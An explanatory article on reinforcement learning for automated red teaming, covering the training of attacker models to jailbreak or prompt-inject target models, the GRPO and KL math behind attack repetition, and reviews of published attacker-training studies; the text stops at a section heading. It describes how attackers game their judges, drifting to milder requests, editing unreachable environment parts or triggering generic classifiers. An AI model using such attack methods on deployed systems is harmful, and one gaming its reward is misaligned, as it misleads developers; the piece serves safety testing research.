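# Why reinforcement learning struggles in automated red teaming: missing attack knowledge, repetitive attacks and rare rewards

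## How a language model is trained to attack another, and the three problems

Automated red teaming uses one language model to find inputs that make another misbehave. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines AI red teaming more broadly as a structured testing effort, often with adversarial methods, that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities in a system. Developers do it before release so that they can fix what they find. At first people wrote the attacks by hand, and many still do. From 2022 onward, researchers also used reinforcement learning to train language models to write them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well. The model that writes the attacks is the attacker, and the model it attacks is the target, which some papers call the victim or the defender.

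Reinforcement learning can train an attacker without anyone knowing in advance what a good attack looks like, because the target's reply shows whether an attack worked. But attackers trained this way often learn very little, or learn one type of attack and repeat it.

### Why developers want a trained attacker

Human testers are slow and expensive, and a developer needs many attacks, both to test a model and to train it for safety by rewarding it for resisting them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, explains that a model trained on a limited set of attacks quickly overfits to their patterns and stays vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. OpenAI now uses a trained attacker to supply some of the attacks for its production models.

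One simpler way to automate attacks is to use a fixed template, a ready-made wrapper into which the tester drops any request. A template takes almost no effort to use, but it cannot adapt to a defense, so a low success rate for templates is weak evidence of safety. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) note in *PISmith* that some defenses that had stopped nearly every attack failed, partly or completely, once attackers tailored their methods to them.

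In prompted search, an off-the-shelf language model writes an attack, reads the target's reply and adapts its next attempt, either in one running conversation (the PAIR method) or along the branches of a tree (TAP). The attacking model's weights never change, so it has to repeat the whole search for each new goal. Other methods optimize strings of text directly, but Wallace and colleagues point out that these often need access to the target's internals and have difficulty transferring to other models.

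With a trained attacker, most of the computation happens once, during training. The attacker can then write attacks for goals it has never seen, without a new search for each. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists as a limitation that its training is slow and needs a lot of hardware, because a target, a classifier and a safety judge must supply the rewards. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how many attacks the developer wants. Yin and colleagues counted queries to the target and found that their trained attacker needed fewer in total than the search methods did.

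### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt, typed by an adversary, that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that diverts the model from its user's task, making the user the victim. NIST attributes this weakness to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. Willison (2024), a blogger on software and language models, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The two categories do overlap somewhat. Both NIST and Wallace and colleagues also recognize a *direct* prompt injection, in which the user types an instruction meant to override the application developer's rules, and an injected text can itself contain a jailbreak.

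Researchers have used nearly the same procedure to train attackers to get past a model's refusals and to get a model to treat data as an instruction, so findings about the procedure should apply to both. Findings about particular attacks may not, because the two tasks take different skills. Example attacks for one are probably of limited use for the other.

Success is also judged differently for injections and jailbreaks. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, software checks whether the injected action changed the environment. For a jailbreak, a person or a model has to read the reply and decide whether it is harmful and whether it answers the request, which leaves more room for error. A jailbreak attacker can also drift from its goal and ask for something milder, so Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to catch this. An injection attacker can cheat too,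 for example by editing parts of the environment that no real adversary could reach. Wallace and colleagues give those attacks a reward of zero.

### One step of training

At each step, the training program draws a goal, *x*, from a list. For a jailbreak, *x* is a request that the target should refuse; for an injection, it is an action such as sending private data to an outside address. The attacker reads *x* and writes an attack, *y*. The program passes *y* to the target, either as a message or inside a document, and the target produces a reply, *z*. A judge, either a classifier or another language model, decides whether the attack succeeded. This verdict determines the reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The program then adjusts the attacker's weights so that attacks like the successful ones become more likely. The loop needs no human, and NIST notes that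 query access to the target is enough.

The attacker's policy, written π<sub>θ</sub>, is its probability distribution over the attacks it may write for a given goal, with θ standing for its weights. Guo and colleagues write the objective of training as

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y,z)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

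The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score over goals from the list *D* and the attacks that the attacker currently writes for them. The second term penalizes the attacker for moving away from the reference model π<sub>ref</sub>, which is the attacker before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and the weight β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. To estimate the divergence, one samples many attacks from the current policy, divides each attack's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the policy has not changed and large if the attacker now favors text that it would almost never have produced before.

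The penalty is there because scoring is imperfect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, describes it as the standard guard against over-optimizing the reward model, which happens when training produces text that scores well without being good. The drawback in red teaming is that an attacker that starts with little knowledge of attacks has to change a lot, and the penalty grows as it moves further from its starting point.

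Most of the updating uses one of two algorithms. Early trained attackers mainly used the first, and some recent ones use the second, according to the survey of earlier work in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026).

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO compares the reward for each attempt with the reward that a learned value function predicted. If the reward was higher than predicted, PPO makes the choices behind that attempt more probable, and if it was lower, less probable. Because unrestrained updates are often destructively large, PPO also clips each update, so that training gains nothing by moving the probability of a choice more than a set fraction, such as 20 percent, from its old value.

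The value function is usually another network about as big as the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to do without it. For each goal the attacker writes a group of *G* attacks, the judge gives them rewards *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>G</sub>, and the group's own average takes the place of the prediction. The advantage of attack *i*, the number that says how strongly to encourage or discourage it, is

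$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The numerator is positive for an attack that beat its group's average reward and negative for one that scored below it. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of rewards in the group. Dividing by it puts different groups on a common scale. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every token (word or word fragment) in attack *i* gets the same advantage. The update then applies PPO's clipping and adds the KL penalty to the training loss. Clipping compares the policy with the version that wrote the current group of attacks, while the KL penalty compares it with the reference model. Guo and colleagues print the formula with the reference model in both places, which departs from the original.

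The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that a GRPO advantage only measures how an attempt compares with other attempts at the same prompt. If every attack in a group fails, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the rewards for that goal. This is one reason to use large groups. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, while Guo and colleagues sampled six attacks per goal.

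Guo and colleagues preferred GRPO to PPO partly because they expected comparison within a group to cope better with rare rewards, though the formula gives little support for that. Their better reason was that variety is a property of whole attacks. GRPO compares a group of whole attacks on the same goal, so variety is natural to measure there, whereas PPO estimates advantages token by token.

### Measuring success and variety

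The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. ASR@*k* is the share of goals that the attacker achieves at least once in *k* attempts. Yin and colleagues report both ASR@10 and ASR@1, the single-attempt rate averaged over ten tries. Together, the two rates show whether successes are concentrated on a few goals or spread across many. With an ASR@1 of 10 percent, ASR@10 is also 10 percent if the attacker always succeeds on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest, but 100 percent if it succeeds exactly once in ten tries on every goal.

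Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because papers define and judge success differently. Wallace and colleagues use "ASR" for the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds, which is closer to what others call ASR@*k*. Mohammedalamen and colleagues do not use a language model as judge, citing evidence that such judges can do no better than chance on adversarial material. Instead, they count a success when the reply is close enough in meaning to a reference answer and contains no refusal words. They acknowledge that some reference answers may themselves be refusals, which can inflate the rate.

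For variety there are two usual measures. BLEU, a score from machine translation, reflects how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the attacker's other attacks as the references, so a high score means repetition. Guo and colleagues average it over sequences of one to five words. The other measure compares meanings. An embedding model turns each attack *y* into a vector φ(*y*), placing texts with similar meanings close together, and the cosine similarity of two attacks is

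$$\frac{\phi(y)\cdot\phi(y')}{\|\phi(y)\|\,\|\phi(y')\|}$$

which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. Subtracting it from 1 gives the embedding distance.

An attacker can lower its Self-BLEU by paraphrasing itself, while embedding distance is harder to raise that way. Neither measure isolates an attack's strategy, which is how the attack works, as distinct from its wording and what it asks for. An attacker that uses the same strategy on fifty unrelated topics can therefore score as diverse on both.

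### The three problems

Guo and colleagues name three obstacles to reinforcement learning in automated red teaming. The attacker lacks knowledge of jailbreaks, it gets "trapped in local optimality", and it rarely receives a reward.

Lack of knowledge matters because reinforcement learning can only reward attacks that the attacker already writes at least occasionally. Evidence from mathematics suggests that this limit may be tight. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote among *K* answers but did not raise the share of problems that the model solved at least once in *K* tries. The model had become more reliable at what it could already do. This result comes from one model on two benchmarks, and longer training might have a different effect, but if attackers resemble that model, a strategy missing at the start will tend to stay missing.

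A local optimum is a solution that is better than any similar solution but isn't the best available. An attacker that has found one working attack gets more reward, on average, by repeating it than by trying something new that will probably fail. The expected reward term in the objective is the same for a hundred copies of one successful attack as for a hundred different ones, so that term doesn't reward variety. Other researchers call the result mode collapse and often track it through entropy, a measure of how spread out the attacker's choices are.

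A sparse reward is zero for nearly every attempt. A dense reward also gives failed attempts a score, for instance by how close the target's reply came to a reference answer, but the attacker may then learn to score well without succeeding. Sparse rewards waste most of the training, and Yin and colleagues argue that they also make attacks more repetitive, because an attacker that has only a few successes to learn from copies their accidental features.

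Reinforcement learning uses the same arithmetic for other tasks, such as mathematics. There, a program typically gives 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not, a rule that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out for GRPO. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes a familiar problem with hard questions: most attempts score 0, so the group offers little guidance. Red teaming also requires variety, because a red teamer wants to find all the attacks that work, whereas a mathematics model can solve every equation by the same sound method.

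The people who train mathematics models can also choose the problems. *DeepSeekMath* began reinforcement learning with a model that already answered 82.9 percent of the questions correctly on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 46.8 percent on the harder MATH set, so the model succeeded often from the first step. When a model rarely succeeds, its developer can start with easier problems and work up. How hard an attacker's task is depends mostly on the target and its defenses, which, Yin and colleagues write, "cannot be easily adjusted during training". That is true for a tester who can only query a finished system, but a developer who holds the target's weights can train the attacker first on a weakened target, a copy with reduced safety training, so that some early attacks succeed.

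## A worked example: why rare success leads to repetition

Suppose an attacker is starting training against a well-defended target. About 99.4 percent of the attacks it writes never work. Strategy A makes up 0.3 percent of its attacks and succeeds 90 percent of the time. Strategy B makes up another 0.3 percent and succeeds 80 percent of the time. Strategy C always succeeds, but the attacker has only a one in a trillion chance of writing it. The attacker's overall success rate is therefore 0.003 × 0.9 + 0.003 × 0.8, or about 0.5 percent. The numbers are invented, and real strategies are harder to separate, but this attacker runs into all three problems.

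### Most groups carry no information

Suppose we train with GRPO and six attacks per goal, as Guo and colleagues did. At a 0.5 percent success rate, the chance that all six fail is 0.995<sup>6</sup>, or 97 percent. The rewards in such a group give no gradient, meaning no direction in which to adjust the weights. The KL penalty still applies, but it can only pull the attacker back toward the reference model. If the success rate were 25 percent, all six attacks would fail in 18 percent of groups and all six would succeed in 0.02 percent. The other 82 percent would contain both successes and failures, so the attacker could learn from them.

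Larger groups help only to a limited extent, because they place more of the failures in a group with a success but don't produce more successes to learn from. About 30 of 6,000 attempts succeed whatever the group size. Groups of six cover 1,000 goals and yield about 30 useful groups, while groups of 64 cover about 94 goals and yield about 26.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that REINFORCE and RLOO, two simpler methods, also get no gradient when every attempt at a prompt fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the model. The tasks that most require new behavior therefore give no reward signal, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out.

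When one attack in a group of six succeeds, the mean reward is 1/6 and the standard deviation is about 0.373, so the successful attack gets an advantage of +2.24 and each failure gets −0.45. The success counts five times as much as any single failure. The five failures together weigh as much as the success, and Yin and colleagues argue that failures can dilute rare successes. But the failures only push the attacker away from five texts, while the success pushes it toward one. At a success rate of 0.5 percent, about 99 percent of the groups with any success have exactly one, so nearly every useful update makes one particular text more likely, including its accidental features.

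### The optimum favors one strategy

Suppose the attacker gets past this stage and training runs to completion. The KL-penalized objective has an exact best solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Fix a goal, and let *R*(*y*) be the expected reward of attack *y*, which for a 0-or-1 reward is its chance of success. The task is to choose probabilities π(*y*) that add up to 1 and maximize

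$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) to zero gives

$$R(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

and solving for π(*y*) gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

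where *Z* is whatever number makes the total 1. Each attack keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its chance of success.

*Z* cancels when we compare two strategies. A and B start equally likely, so the optimal policy uses A exp((0.9 − 0.8)/β) times as often as B. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that TRL, a software library for training language models, originally set β to 0.04. At that value, the ratio is about 12 and A's share is 92 percent. At β = 0.01, the ratio is about 22,000 and A's share is over 99.99 percent. A red teamer would want to know about B, which works eight times out of ten, but only about one attack in 22,000 would use it.

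*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that repetition is often the correct solution to the objective as written, whichever algorithm optimizes it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this result. When the gap between the best and second-best reward is large enough relative to β, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on one strategy. The paper proves the same for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, an alternative to KL.

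*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. The exponential factor is never zero, so every output that the reference model could produce keeps some probability, and the model "cannot collapse". This is true if collapse means a probability of exactly zero, but a red teamer with a limited number of attempts is unlikely to see an output whose probability is close to zero. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which models training with an unreliable judge, allows for both views. Any β above zero prevents total collapse onto wrong answers, but as β shrinks the policy may settle arbitrarily close to it.

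Raising β does protect B, but it greatly lowers the success rate. At β = 0.25, A is only one and a half times as common as B, but about 84 percent of the attacks are still the kind that never work, and the overall success rate is only 13 percent. Experiments show the same trade-off. *PrAg-PO* found that a stronger penalty delayed collapse in mathematics training but substantially lowered accuracy. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) found that a stronger penalty made attacks more varied but much less effective.

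The calculation for A and B assumes that every A attack has the same 90 percent chance of working. Suppose instead that 90 percent of A's wordings and 80 percent of B's always work, and the rest never do. For small β, the optimum then keeps the working versions of both strategies, and A's share is only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53 percent. Real targets probably fall between these two cases, because some wordings are better than others and the target's replies are partly random.

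*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyzes the case in which each output either always passes or always fails. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches the reference model with its failures removed and the proportions among its successes unchanged. This would be a very good result for a red teamer, because every attack would work and the working attacks would be as varied as they were in the reference model.

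Dymetman doubts that training reaches this ideal. A language model can easily memorize one successful text, but reproducing the right spread over all of them is much harder, and some models cannot represent that spread. If the model cannot reach the ideal, a small β favors whichever attainable policy fails least, which tends to be a narrow one. Dymetman demonstrates this with a tiny model that writes three-token sequences and picks each token based only on the one before it. Of the 27 possible sequences, nine count as correct. At β = 0.2 the trained model put 97 percent of its probability on three of the nine, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 percent on one. Dymetman computed these results exactly, so they were not due to sampling luck. The same model could have come much closer to the ideal spread, but only by failing more often.

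### Losing an equally good strategy by chance

Now suppose A and B both succeed 90 percent of the time. The exponential factors are equal, so the optimum keeps the two strategies in their starting proportions at any β. GX-Chen and colleagues point out the drawback that lowering β doesn't help a rare strategy catch up with a common one that works equally well. But A and B started out equally common, so in theory the attacker should keep using both.

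In practice, training uses a limited number of samples. Early on, almost every useful group contains a single success, so each update favors A or B and almost never both. Even if the two strategies remained equally likely, the first four successes would all come from the same one an eighth of the time. In fact, each success makes its strategy more common in the next round. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) compares this to Pólya's urn, a probability model in which a player draws a ball and returns it along with another of the same color, so early luck has a lasting effect.

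They tested the idea on a toy policy that chose among 20 outputs, three of them correct. When the three correct outputs started out equally likely, GRPO still concentrated on one of them in each of five runs, choosing the first output three times and the other two once each. When one correct output started out more likely than the others, even with starting probabilities in a ratio of only 1.5 to 1.2 to 1, GRPO concentrated on that output in all five runs. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the loss of variety.

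A strategy that has become rare is difficult to recover. Once its probability falls far below one over the group size, most groups contain no example of it, and it shrinks further whenever training makes something else more likely. The toy example probably exaggerates how fast an attacker loses strategies. Lochab and colleagues used no KL penalty, which would have pulled the proportions back toward their starting values, and a real attacker works on many goals at once, so a strategy missing from one group may appear in another.

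Theorists disagree about how much of this is luck. According to Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, GRPO without sampling noise preserves the proportions of equally correct strategies. Finite batches then make the proportions wander until only a few strategies are left, much as gene variants disappear by chance from a small population. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximizing expected reward causes collapse even with perfect exploration and no noise. In their model the ratio of two strategies' probabilities changes over time as

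$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B}=p_A a_A-p_B a_B$$

where *a* is a strategy's advantage. If the advantages are equal and positive, whichever strategy is ahead pulls further ahead, because its own probability multiplies its update.

The two results differ because they rest on different models of an update. Sinha and colleagues assume ordinary gradient ascent on a separate score for each outcome, while Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use a geometry in which the multiplying probability cancels out. A real language model fits neither description exactly because it shares its weights across everything it writes. The dispute matters fairly little for red teaming, since both sides expect variety to shrink in real training, and even in the equation above an exact tie lasts only until chance breaks it.

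### A strategy the attacker never tries

C is the best strategy, but the attacker would have to write it at least once before any reward could reinforce it. The chance of that in 30,000 attempts, or 5,000 groups of six, is about three in 100 million, however well C works.

At β = 0.04, C makes up only about four billionths of the optimum because its starting probability is so low. As β falls, the exponential factor eventually outweighs any such disadvantage. C overtakes A below a β of about 0.0046, and at β = 0.001 the optimum is almost entirely C. Even so, an attacker trained at β = 0.001 would almost certainly never write a C attack and would probably settle on A. A proof that the optimum contains a strategy is therefore no evidence that training will find it.

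C could become more likely indirectly, since an update that favors A changes weights that C also depends on. Huang and colleagues looked for this effect among correct solutions to mathematics problems. They found that an update toward one solution tended to raise the probability of others that used the same method, but had a weak or negative effect on solutions that used a different one. If attacks behave similarly, learning A will do little to make C more likely, and may make it less likely.

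In mathematics and programming too, researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can find behavior that the starting model lacks. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that trained models did better than their base models with a few attempts per problem, but worse with tens or hundreds. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models question by question, mostly with thousands of attempts at each. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its base model never did, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. On a leg-counting puzzle, a trained model answered 28 percent of questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 4 percent for its base model. With 1,024 attempts per question, the trained model solved 30 percent and the base model 40 percent.

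*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that these comparisons give base models credit for right answers reached by faulty reasoning. When it also required correct reasoning, it found that training improved results at every number of attempts. The objection is reasonable in mathematics but applies less to red teaming, where an attack that works by luck still exposes a weakness.

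Models have also clearly learned tasks they had never solved. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on programming tasks that were beyond it. Training with a pass-or-fail reward failed at first. After a warm-up that gave partial credit for each test a program passed, the same pass-or-fail reward raised the model's success rate to nearly 100 percent. Partial credit doesn't always work, though. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) used a graph-search task that their base model never solved. Neither dense rewards, which give partial credit, nor incentives for diversity helped, but adding easier examples worked without any change to the algorithm. I can only guess why the results differed, but partial credit presumably helps only when earning it leads toward a full solution. In both successes, the researchers gave the model an intermediate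 way to earn reward, and the hard task's pass-or-fail reward became useful only afterward.

### How each problem leads to the next

The attacker starts with only a faint knowledge of A and B, so it rarely succeeds. A few lucky attacks therefore shape the training, and the attacker copies them closely. The more it copies them, the less often it tries anything else, so the gaps in its knowledge remain. Yin and colleagues describe this loop in prompt injection, where the attacker's entropy fell before it had found attacks that worked broadly.

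Repetition can also make success rare again. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy in mathematics dropped abruptly after a long period of improvement under five training recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty. They attribute the drop to the loss of strategies, since a varied set of problems requires more than one strategy. An attacker's success rate might drop for the same reason if its goals are varied.

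A change in the target would have a similar effect. Suppose the attacker has reached the optimum for β = 0.01 in the original example, so that it almost always uses A, and the developer then trains the target to resist A. Nearly every group would again receive only zero rewards. B would still work 80 percent of the time, but the attacker would try it only once in 22,000 attacks, about 66 times less often than the three in 1,000 before training. The KL penalty would slowly pull the attacker back toward the reference model, where B is more common. Without that penalty, the attacker would not improve until it happened to sample a successful attack.

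## The first trained attackers and rewards for novelty

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind and New York University, introduced reinforcement learning to automated red teaming. The target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a chatbot built on a 280-billion-parameter language model, and the attacker was the same Gopher model with a different prompt. The attacker had no assigned goals. It wrote questions to open a conversation, and a question succeeded if the chatbot's reply was offensive. The judge was a smaller Gopher model trained on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots.

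Before any training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7 percent of them drew an offensive reply. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned the attacker on these successful questions, which raised the rate to 8.7 percent, and then applied reinforcement learning with A2C, an older algorithm related to PPO. The reward was −log(1 − *r*), where *r* was the judge's estimated probability that a reply was offensive. This reward is about 0.7 when *r* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *r* is 0.99, so the attacker gained most from replies that the judge rated as almost certainly offensive.

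They added a KL penalty to keep the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-reward question. In the training loss, they weighted the penalty by α and the reward by 1 − α, so the ratio α/(1 − α) serves as β. They tried three values of α, giving ratios of 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker before training | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
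| After supervised training | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human testers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

The penalty, weighted by α, was meant to keep the attacker from repeating the same question. At α = 0.4, the attacker was about as effective as the human testers and nearly as varied. At α = 0.3, it succeeded three times as often, but 78 percent of its questions contained the same word because it kept rephrasing one hypothetical question.

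Rare rewards probably don't explain why the attacker became repetitive. At a success rate of 8.7 percent, six attempts include at least one success about 42 percent of the time, so the attacker had plenty to learn from. One would expect it to repeat itself if repetition is close to the best solution to the objective.

*No Offense Taken* (2023), a smaller follow-up, also ran into rare rewards. It used GPT-2 Large as the attacker and started reinforcement learning from two supervised models. The better one already drew offensive replies 42 percent of the time, and reinforcement learning raised that to 69 percent while Self-BLEU rose from 51 to 59. The weaker one started at 3.7 percent and reached only 4.2 percent.

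By 2023 researchers had begun to reward variety directly. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) included a reward for diversity among the prompts in each training batch. When the researchers removed it, the attacker converged on a very narrow set of prompts, whether it sought toxic text or false statements. But the reward compared prompts only within a batch, so an attacker could write the same varied batch at every step and receive the full diversity reward each time.

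### Curiosity-driven red teaming

Hong and colleagues blamed repetition on two features of the standard objective. First, maximizing reward pushes the policy toward determinism, as in the worked example. Second, the objective doesn't encourage the attacker to try new attacks, because neither the reward nor the KL penalty changes when it repeats one. A policy can therefore stay somewhat random and still produce only attacks it has already written.

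They answered the first problem with an entropy bonus and the second with novelty rewards, an idea from research on curiosity in reinforcement learning. Let *x* now stand for whatever text prompts the attacker, since these attackers had no goals either. The full objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[R(z)-\lambda_E\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\sum_i\lambda_i B_i(y)\Big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

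The entropy bonus is the term with weight λ<sub>E</sub>. It is larger the less likely the attacker was to write *y*, and its average is the policy's entropy. Leaving out the novelty rewards *B<sub>i</sub>* for a moment, the same derivation as in the worked example gives the optimum

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\frac{\beta}{\beta+\lambda_E}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta+\lambda_E}\right)$$

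Hong and colleagues set β to 0.001 and λ<sub>E</sub> to 0.01. The formula then raises each starting probability to the power 1/11, which greatly weakens the influence of the reference model. They wanted to weaken it because an attacker should not stay close to a reference model that is bad at red teaming.

The entropy bonus does much less for strategy B, which works 80 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for strategy A. If both strategies have the same number of possible wordings, the optimal attacker still uses A about 8,900 times as often as B. It can earn the bonus by using many different wordings of A. The best weight for the bonus may also change during training, and Yin and colleagues later controlled entropy adaptively.

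The novelty rewards compare each attack with *H*, the set of everything the attacker has written since training began. One is the negative of the attack's Self-BLEU score against *H*, and the other is the negative of its average cosine similarity to *H*. (Hong and colleagues print a sum rather than an average, but they describe the reward as bounded, which fits an average.) Each repetition adds another copy to *H*, so an attack earns less novelty reward as the attacker repeats it. Both novelty rewards had a weight of 1. A's advantage over B is 0.1, so B becomes the better choice once overuse has lowered A's novelty reward by more than that. A fixed KL penalty or entropy bonus cannot cause this switch, because neither depends on what the attacker wrote earlier.

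The attacker was a version of GPT-2 with only 137 million parameters, trained with PPO. In one task, it received the first four words of a film review and added a few more, and another GPT-2 continued the text. In the other task, it read three ordinary instructions and wrote a fourth for a target trained to follow instructions, either a version of GPT-2 or the larger Dolly-v2-7B. A hate-speech classifier scored the replies. The baselines were two prompting methods, plain reinforcement learning as in Perez and colleagues, and a variant based on Casper and colleagues that rewarded variety in the target's replies.

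On film reviews, the curiosity-driven attacker succeeded about as often as the other trained attackers, and its attacks were more varied in wording and meaning. On instructions, it also succeeded more often than the others against both targets. Rewarding variety in the replies worked less well, because one prompt can draw many different replies and the attacker tended to repeat such prompts.

Hong and colleagues suggest that effective instructions are hard to find, so an attacker that explores more will find more of them. A more specific reason comes from the objective. When every attempt fails, the toxicity reward is nearly the same for each, but the novelty rewards still differ, so the attacker keeps changing its attacks. The novelty rewards don't show which changes lead toward success, though, so they should help only when successful attacks are common enough to find by chance.

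They also tested the parts of the method separately. The entropy bonus alone slightly raised success and variety of meaning but did not improve Self-BLEU. A higher sampling temperature, which makes word choices more random, increased variety but fell far short of the full method. Each novelty reward helped, and all three terms together produced the most variety.

The weights have to be chosen carefully. An entropy weight of 1.0 reduced success considerably, and Hong and colleagues warn that novelty can dominate the objective. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that a diversity reward sometimes improved both success and variety, but made training less stable and caused some runs to collapse.

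### New subjects, similar attacks

Hong and colleagues tested their small attacker on LLaMA2-7b-chat, a Meta model with extensive safety training, and it found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier rated as toxic. In a pilot study, 16 people with five minutes each found none. But one of the published replies is a polite explanation that a language model cannot become a doctor, which the classifier rated as 94 percent likely to be toxic. The other three examples in the main text are about as harmless. At least some of the 196 successes were therefore classifier errors, which people trying to provoke toxic text had no reason to look for.

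Even an accurate toxicity classifier counts a toxic reply on any subject as a success, so an attacker can earn novelty rewards by insulting one group after another while provoking the target in the same way each time.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested the curiosity reward on a harder target, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Plain reinforcement learning succeeded on 96 percent of attempts but scored just 0.02 for diversity, measured using cosine similarity. Curiosity raised diversity to 0.08, but success fell to 69 percent and varied widely across three runs. Prompting without training scored 0.24 for diversity but almost never succeeded. Beutel and colleagues found the curiosity attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye".

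The attackers also had specific goals. When only replies that met those goals counted, plain reinforcement learning had a success rate of 0 percent and the curiosity method 1 percent. Both attackers had learned to set off a general moderation classifier, which was all that their success reward required.

The comparison slightly disadvantages the curiosity method because Hong and colleagues measured everything the attacker wrote during training, while Beutel and colleagues tested the finished attacker and had it always choose its most likely words. A reward that shrinks when attacks are repeated can lead an attacker to try many attacks over the course of training, even if it produces little variety at any one point. Red teamers can save all the attacks from training, but if they want an attacker they can reuse, they have only the final policy.

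Beutel and colleagues' method gives each goal its own judge and rewards an attack for differing from earlier attempts at the same goal, an approach that later work developed further. To compare style rather than subject, they remove the component of each attack's embedding that lies in the directions spanned by the goals. Their attacker reached a style diversity of 0.48, against 0.21 for curiosity, and triggered the moderation classifier 79 percent of the time. But it met the assigned goal only 3 percent of the time, so it too had mostly learned to trigger the general classifier.

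Later papers reported similar limits. In *Active Attacks* (2025), PPO with a novelty reward still converged on prompts in a single category of harm. *PIPETTE* (2026) found that prompt-injection attackers could satisfy diversity terms by rewording a few strategies.

### DiveR-CT: success as a requirement

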